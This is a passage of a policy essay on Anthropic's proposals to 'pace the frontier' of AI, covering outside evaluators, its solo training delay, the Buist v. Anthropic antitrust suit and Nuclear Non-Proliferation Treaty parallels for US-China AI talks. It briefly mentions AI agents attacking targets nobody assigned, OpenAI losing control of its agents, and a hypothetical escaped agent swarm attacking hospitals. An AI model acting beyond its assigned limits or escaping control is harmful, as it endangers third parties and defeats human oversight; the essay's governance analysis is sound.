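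That would improve on what outsiders had before. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers this the most revealing line in Amodei's essay.

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, an AI safety non-profit, assess its models and safety practices. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The finding supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and it comes from an organization that doesn't sell models. But METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to keep its access, so it isn't completely free of pressure.

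Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a damning report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

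Evaluators may also get less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wrote in December that the developers were doing good things but not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. That reason is believable, but it lets a developer decide what counts as a secret unless an outsider can challenge the decision.

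Amodei wants evaluators to check that developers keep their commitments, report incidents and assess alignment. He doesn't mention checking whether a limit is still necessary or whether competitors have been exchanging release plans, both of which matter to customers. The evaluators' right to publish helps somewhat, because an evaluator who thought a pause had gone on too long could say so.

Amodei also calls the evaluators the key to verifying "any pacing commitments", so the same people might later check whether each developer is keeping a joint promise. An organization working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI would know about both companies' unreleased models and would need strict rules against passing information from one company to the other.

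### Slowing down alone

In February 2026 Anthropic argued against pausing alone, saying that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Futurism reported. In June it offered to slow down if its competitors verifiably did the same. Infobae noted that in the September essay, Anthropic agreed to unconditional inspection but still made slowing down depend on others.

By November 30 that had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced several steps that didn't depend on competitors. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January, and might wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before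 using it in research meant to make the next one more capable. Safety and security research could start immediately.

The two-week wait is short. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 180 days, the wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8%, and probably by less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen the cycle by up to a third or a half.

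Anthropic's staffing is more encouraging, because an honest slowdown should shift people from building models to safety. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Some of this work also helps the business, since it protects the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Anthropic says it fixed over 18,000 security issues during the delay, but that count doesn't show how many were serious.

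Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches concedes that the prospectus makes the delay believable, because a false statement in one carries legal risk.

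Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It held back the general release of some newer models. So far the slowdown seems to have done Anthropic little harm, so it is weak evidence of good motives. It has probably done customers little harm either.

A company that slows down alone doesn't break Section 1. But Anthropic slowed down after its main competitors had publicly agreed that the industry should, so a plaintiff could argue that the delay was its part of a deal. The main evidence against this is that Anthropic no longer asked for anything in return, whereas a cartel member would normally want assurance from its competitors before holding back output. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack is easier to explain as independent, because OpenAI had just lost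 control of its agents.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people filed the subscribers' lawsuit on September 18 in a federal court in northern California, six days after Amodei's first essay. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, reports that the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction.

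The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, only press reports and statements by named executives. Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that they also allege coordination began months before September.

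The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that Amodei knew coordination might be illegal. The request is weak evidence of a cartel, because a careful lawyer would tell an honest company to ask for a waiver too. Altman's refusal to wait looks worse if he was planning a joint cap on training runs, but not if he was planning only joint safety tests.

To get past the first stage, the plaintiffs need facts that plausibly suggest an agreement to act. Four chief executives can all believe that their industry should slow down and still race one another. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Musk's reply was three words long and Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners. But if all four developers later adopted the same unusual limit at the same time, their September statements would become much stronger evidence of an agreement.

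The subscribers who sued object to competitors deciding among themselves "that competition is too dangerous". They don't claim that the safety concerns are false, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The Supreme Court's decision on the engineers likewise didn't depend on whether cheap engineering was really dangerous. So a victory for the subscribers wouldn't show that the slowdown was a bad idea.

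The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing harm. If a subscription costs $20 a month, a subscriber paid about $4 between the essay and the lawsuit. Even if the alleged pact had already made the service 10% less valuable, the loss would be 40 cents, and Anthropic released a better model four days later. Most of the loss would come later, as the difference between the models subscribers get and the ones an unrestrained race would have produced, which nobody can observe. Subscribers would also lose something if each developer slowed down independently, so the plaintiffs have to show how much of the loss came from an agreement.

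Subscribers may find it easier to get an injunction than damages, because a threatened loss can be enough. Small losses can also add up to large damages for the companies. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, tripled damages would total $720 million.

SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and send its dispute with its users to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026), and by November 16 the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling is procedural, so it doesn't help show whether an agreement exists. But if the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could ask for records of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed during their weeks of joint work. In arbitration, which is usually private, outsiders might never see such records.

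Some of the same companies are also accused of not slowing down enough. On November 12 several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies can't prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the court ordered a freeze, the developers could obey without agreeing on anything among themselves.

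### How the proposals score

The table separates the joint limits that Amodei proposed in September from the steps Anthropic has taken alone.

| Test | Proposed joint limits | Anthropic's own slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identified | Met: AI that helps build its successors, and agents that attack targets nobody assigned | Met: theft of model weights and poor alignment, though Anthropic says no incident caused the delay |
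| Limits on members' own work | Met in the proposal: limits would cover training and internal use | Met: later training and a 14-day wait |
| Open membership | Unknown: step two covers frontier companies in democratic countries, but there are no known admission rules | Not relevant to one company |
| Public terms | Unmet: there is an essay, but no agreed text or triggers | Unmet: Anthropic gave dates but no standard for resuming |
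| Outside checks | Unknown: Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators, but no outsider has a defined role in setting or ending joint limits | Unmet for the delay: its dates come only from Anthropic |
| Expiry | Unmet: no end date, and no specific tests that would lift a limit | Met for the 14-day wait, unmet for the training delay |
| Effect on outsiders | Unknown: no joint limit has come to light | Met so far: competitors can continue, and customers still get new models |

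The joint proposal passes the hazard test more clearly than any other. Part of the evidence comes from METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and measured Anthropic's progress. But the hazard isn't yet specific enough to justify a particular limit. A checkpoint needs a number, such as the success rate at which a model's hacking ability becomes too dangerous, and developers could set that number to suit their own release plans.

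The limits on members' own work also count in the proposal's favor. In Yandle's account, an incumbent would prefer to restrict new products and leave its internal activities alone. Amodei wants to restrict how developers use their newest models internally, which would hold back the leader most. His plan would still let members keep selling their existing models, as an incumbent would want.

The effect on outsiders depends on who they are. A smaller American developer could catch up while the leaders waited. A Chinese developer would also be outside the agreement, but Amodei wants the United States to restrict its supply of advanced chips and stop it from training on American models' outputs. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers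 and regulatory monopolies".

Developers that join a pause in good faith have reason to worry that a competitor might overtake them. But chip controls also affect Chinese developers whose models are far from dangerous, so safety in the narrow sense can't fully explain the controls. Amodei supports them on geopolitical grounds, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That may be a good argument, but it doesn't depend on any particular model being unsafe.

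Members could fairly easily improve the proposals' marks for public terms and expiry by publishing a trigger, a release condition and an end date before any limit begins. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the agenda of their weeks of joint work, outsiders would learn more from it than from another essay.

### The legislative version

In his November essay Amodei put more weight on a law. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News lists. Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models. Evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend that period. The authorities could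 stop the training or use of a model whose safety measures didn't match its capabilities.

The version that sets a waiting period by law does better on several tests. A law is public, the government can enforce it, and the companies don't have to promise one another to slow down. The waiting period has a fixed length, but a regulator could turn it into a longer pause by repeatedly extending it. Members of Congress would need to ask who can challenge an extension and whether the regulator must produce new evidence for it.

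The longer wait would apply only when a model's capabilities had risen greatly. If lawmakers drafted that condition carefully, a weaker developer could keep improving until it approached the frontier, much as the trailing company can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A badly drafted version might make a small developer wait longer because its new model was much better than its old one, even though larger competitors had sold equally capable models for a year.

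Amodei also rejected two provisions that an incumbent might want. He wants federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't think compliance should protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Either position could cost Anthropic money. But it is easy to support them in an essay, so Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will be better evidence.

### A ruse or a collective-action problem?

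Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks for as long as Washington lacks "real leadership". The developers' conduct gives the charge some support, since by Lehane's account three of them worked together for weeks without an exemption. Most joint safety testing is probably legal, and the Justice Department has invited companies to bring it their concerns. An exemption would mainly add permission to restrict output together, which is also what a cartel would want.

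Anthropic also had a commercial reason to ask. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race in September and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader can benefit from slowing everyone down, because its competitors have less chance to overtake it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to PYMNTS, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

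The phrase about commercial advantage also has an innocent meaning. Even a developer that cared only about safety might insist on keeping its position, because of the collective-action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

Amodei has also answered the charge of exclusion. He said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it supported exempted smaller companies (Fortune, 2026). In his second essay, quoted by thezvi, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June out of caution, and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Outsiders can check the release date, but not how much of the lead Anthropic lost or whether safety was its only reason for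 waiting.

The charge that the proposals are a ruse is strongest against a broad antitrust waiver. It is weak against embedded evaluators, which need no exemption, and against a law that would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Congress could therefore make a fair offer: protect safety conversations, require the developers to publish what they discussed, and leave joint limits on output illegal unless a public authority ordered them. Developers that mainly wanted to share warnings and test methods would have little reason to refuse. If they insisted on setting the limits themselves, they would need to explain why an outside authority couldn't do it. The most plausible answer would be that the authority would act too slowly. Amodei wrote in September that passing laws takes time and AI is advancing very quickly.

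## Do the tests still work when governments are the parties?

The last step in Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to start talking about the risks of AI. An observer can ask the same questions about two governments as about two companies, but no antitrust authority has jurisdiction over governments.

In 1978 an American machinists' union sued OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that openly coordinates how much oil its members produce. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1981, largely because it thought judges shouldn't rule on what other governments do with their own oil. Governments can also protect companies from such suits. If the United States and China signed a treaty to limit training runs and each passed a law to carry it out, those laws would impose a limit on output that developers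 couldn't safely agree on among themselves.

Governments also have better reasons for secrecy. An official who warns another country about a dangerous model may not want to reveal how their government found out. But governments can publish the rules they agree on without revealing intelligence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is public, for example, though weapon designs are secret. Secret terms are therefore still a warning sign in agreements between governments, but secret data mostly isn't.

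The outsiders are now other countries and their citizens. A country left out of an agreement between great powers can build its own technology or form a rival group, if it's rich enough. Its citizens can't vote out either government that made the agreement, even if an accident in one of those countries would reach them.

Exclusion is also harder to judge. Two companies that stop a third from selling office paper harm its customers. If five countries stop a sixth from building nuclear weapons, most of the world is probably safer, including the sixth country's neighbours, but the five also keep a source of power for themselves.

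### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, counts countries as nuclear-weapon states if they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. These are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, check that nobody is diverting material from its civilian plants to make bombs.

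The non-nuclear members get two promises in return. Under Article IV, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help should share equipment, materials and knowledge. Under Article VI, every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament. It sets no deadline and no target for the number of warheads.

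India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign, objecting that the treaty stopped new countries from getting the bomb while letting the existing nuclear powers build as many as they liked. China, which had fought a war with India in 1962, tested its first bomb in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date, so it counted as a nuclear power while India was permanently excluded. Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister in 1998, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

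India was right that the treaty discriminates. It also had an interest in objecting, because it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. That interest didn't make its argument wrong, just as a developer's interest in a safety rule doesn't make its argument about the rule wrong.

But an unequal treaty can be good for the countries it treats worse. Each non-nuclear member gives up a weapon it may not want, and in return its neighbours do the same. More than 180 countries have accepted that deal. Their consent counts in the treaty's favour, since a cartel's customers rarely agree to be overcharged, but some countries joined under pressure from an ally.

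The main defence of the treaty is that it reduced proliferation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, three years before its first test. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991.

These numbers don't show how much the treaty contributed. Countries that never wanted a bomb were the most willing to sign, and others felt safe under American protection. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped, but no one can observe what would have happened without it.

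### Five tests for states

The tests for companies need some changes before they fit governments. An observer can ask:

- Can other countries join on the same terms as the leaders?
- Do the leaders limit their own programs?
- Do the countries that hold back share in the benefits?
- Does an outsider inspect the leaders as well as everyone else?
- Do members have to review the agreement on fixed dates, with something at stake?

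The table shows what an observer would have found by applying them to the nuclear treaty at three different times.

| Test | 1970 | 1995 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to join | Any country could join, but the group of five was closed | Nearly every country had joined, and the five were the same | Four nuclear-armed countries are outside, and the five are still the same |
| Limits on leaders | A promise to negotiate | Large American and Russian cuts, made mostly outside the treaty | Far fewer warheads than in the Cold War, but China is adding to its own |
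| Shared benefits | A promise of civilian technology | Partly kept, with suppliers restricting sensitive exports | India has been allowed nuclear trade since 2008 without joining |
| Outside inspection | Required only of non-nuclear members | The same, after inspectors had missed a secret program in Iraq | Stronger, but the weapons of the five remain outside it |
| Review | Every five years, with a decision on extension after 25 | Members gave up the end date | Every five years, with no end date |

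An observer in 1970 would have had good reason to be suspicious, because the countries with the weapons had made firm rules for everyone else and a vague one for themselves. For the next 16 years that suspicion looked justified, as the world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 to about 70,000. The non-nuclear members' best protection was the 25-year term, because the five nuclear powers would eventually have to ask them to extend it.

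By 1995 the Cold War was over and the stock of nuclear warheads was shrinking. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed members to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Indonesia and several other countries wanted successive 25-year periods, which would have kept up the pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm. The members instead extended it indefinitely without a vote. In the same package they agreed to stronger reviews and set a goal of finishing negotiations on a nuclear test ban by 1996.

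Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it. The non-nuclear members had given up a deadline in exchange for promises they couldn't enforce. That choice may still have been reasonable, because an end date carries a risk here that it doesn't carry in antitrust. When a price cartel expires, customers get competition back. If the nuclear treaty had expired, every non-nuclear member would have been free to start a weapons program, and some might have begun preparing years before the date.

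For this reason I would rather states agree to a fixed review with consequences than to a sunset clause. For example, leading states that missed a target might have to accept more inspections or share more technology, while the ban on new weapons stayed in force. The nuclear treaty has regular reviews, but they carry no such consequences, and the 2015 and 2022 review conferences both ended without an agreed final document.

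The members also have no court that can make the five disarm. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed countries at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six hadn't accepted the court's authority. In 2016 the judges dismissed those cases without deciding whether the three countries had broken a duty to negotiate.

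The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them American or Russian. In November 2026, 56 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the leaders of three of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes, China, Russia and the United States, agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) described three-way arms negotiations as neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

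The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails the equality test, but it would have been wrong to oppose it on those grounds alone, because most non-nuclear countries are probably safer with it. That doesn't make every term necessary. The five recognized nuclear states could have accepted a date for cutting their arsenals without weakening the ban on other countries acquiring nuclear weapons.

### What the United States and China have published

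The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place in the United States that September. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, led it, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. The dialogue was part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

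Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and each side published an official text. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), covers AI in three sentences totaling 45 words. The two sides set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", planned to meet again in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

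The American version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. According to the American version, both leaders agreed to use that term, but it doesn't appear in the Chinese list. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

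Most of the rest comes from officials' remarks. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated.

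Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would be on November 27.

So the public has two short texts and some secondhand accounts. That isn't enough for an observer to review a dialogue's safeguards, or to conclude that the private part is impressive or sinister.

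### Applying the tests to the dialogue

Based on public information, the dialogue isn't a cartel, because neither country has agreed to build less or to keep anyone out. It isn't a pacing agreement either, and at this stage is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings.

Human control of military decisions could become a real limit on the leaders' own programs. An army that waits for a person to approve a strike may be slower than one that doesn't, so each government would give up something it wants. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide how much human involvement is enough, including whether it is enough for a general to spend ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets.

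Governments can also harm outsiders by agreeing to do too little. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi sounded more cautious the same day. But if each government held off on safety rules only because the other did, neither would need to promise anything, much like companies in tacit collusion, and other countries would share the danger with no say in the decision. An observer who looked only for limits on output would miss this.

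The published terms provide for no outside inspection. That is tolerable for an exchange of warnings, since a government can ignore a warning it doesn't trust. It would be a serious gap in an agreement to limit training, which each side would expect the other to break. An inspectorate that answered only to Washington and Beijing would solve their trust problem, but it wouldn't tell anyone else whether a limit was justified.

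Both texts mention benefits, but neither promises any to a third country. At the UN Security Council that September, Pakistan warned that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan never signed the nuclear treaty, but it was applying the treaty's Article IV argument to chips and models. It is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

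Other countries will judge the dialogue together with the American chip controls, even though the controls aren't part of it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If Washington asked countries to accept joint limits on AI while denying them the hardware, they would take on duties like those of non-nuclear states without even the promise of the benefits.

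Neither government has described how others could join the dialogue, which is reasonable for an emergency line between two rivals but less so for rules. Both governments have been inconsistent on this point. Asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (translated from Chinese), according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Yet China belongs to a dialogue with one other member. It does say that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

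A cut-off date like the nuclear treaty's would be the warning sign to look for in any written version of the "joint guardrails". If the two governments banned any model above a certain level of capability unless it passed a safety test, the ban could apply equally to American, Chinese and Indian developers. But if they banned such models in any country that didn't already have one, India would be in the position it refused to accept in 1968, whatever its developers did to make their models safe.

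The dialogue has a schedule but no end date or published goals, so a review would have little to measure. The same two governments have been more precise about trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027. They could be as precise about AI without revealing secrets by publishing a definition of an incident and how many times each side used the channel each year.

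The two governments could also say whether they would warn anyone else. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American or Chinese company and began attacking hospitals, computers in Brazil would be as exposed as those in either country. A warning sent only to the other leader would protect the two governments from a misunderstanding but would not alert Brazil. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to limiting the leaders' own companies, and outsiders would have more reason to ask for the terms.
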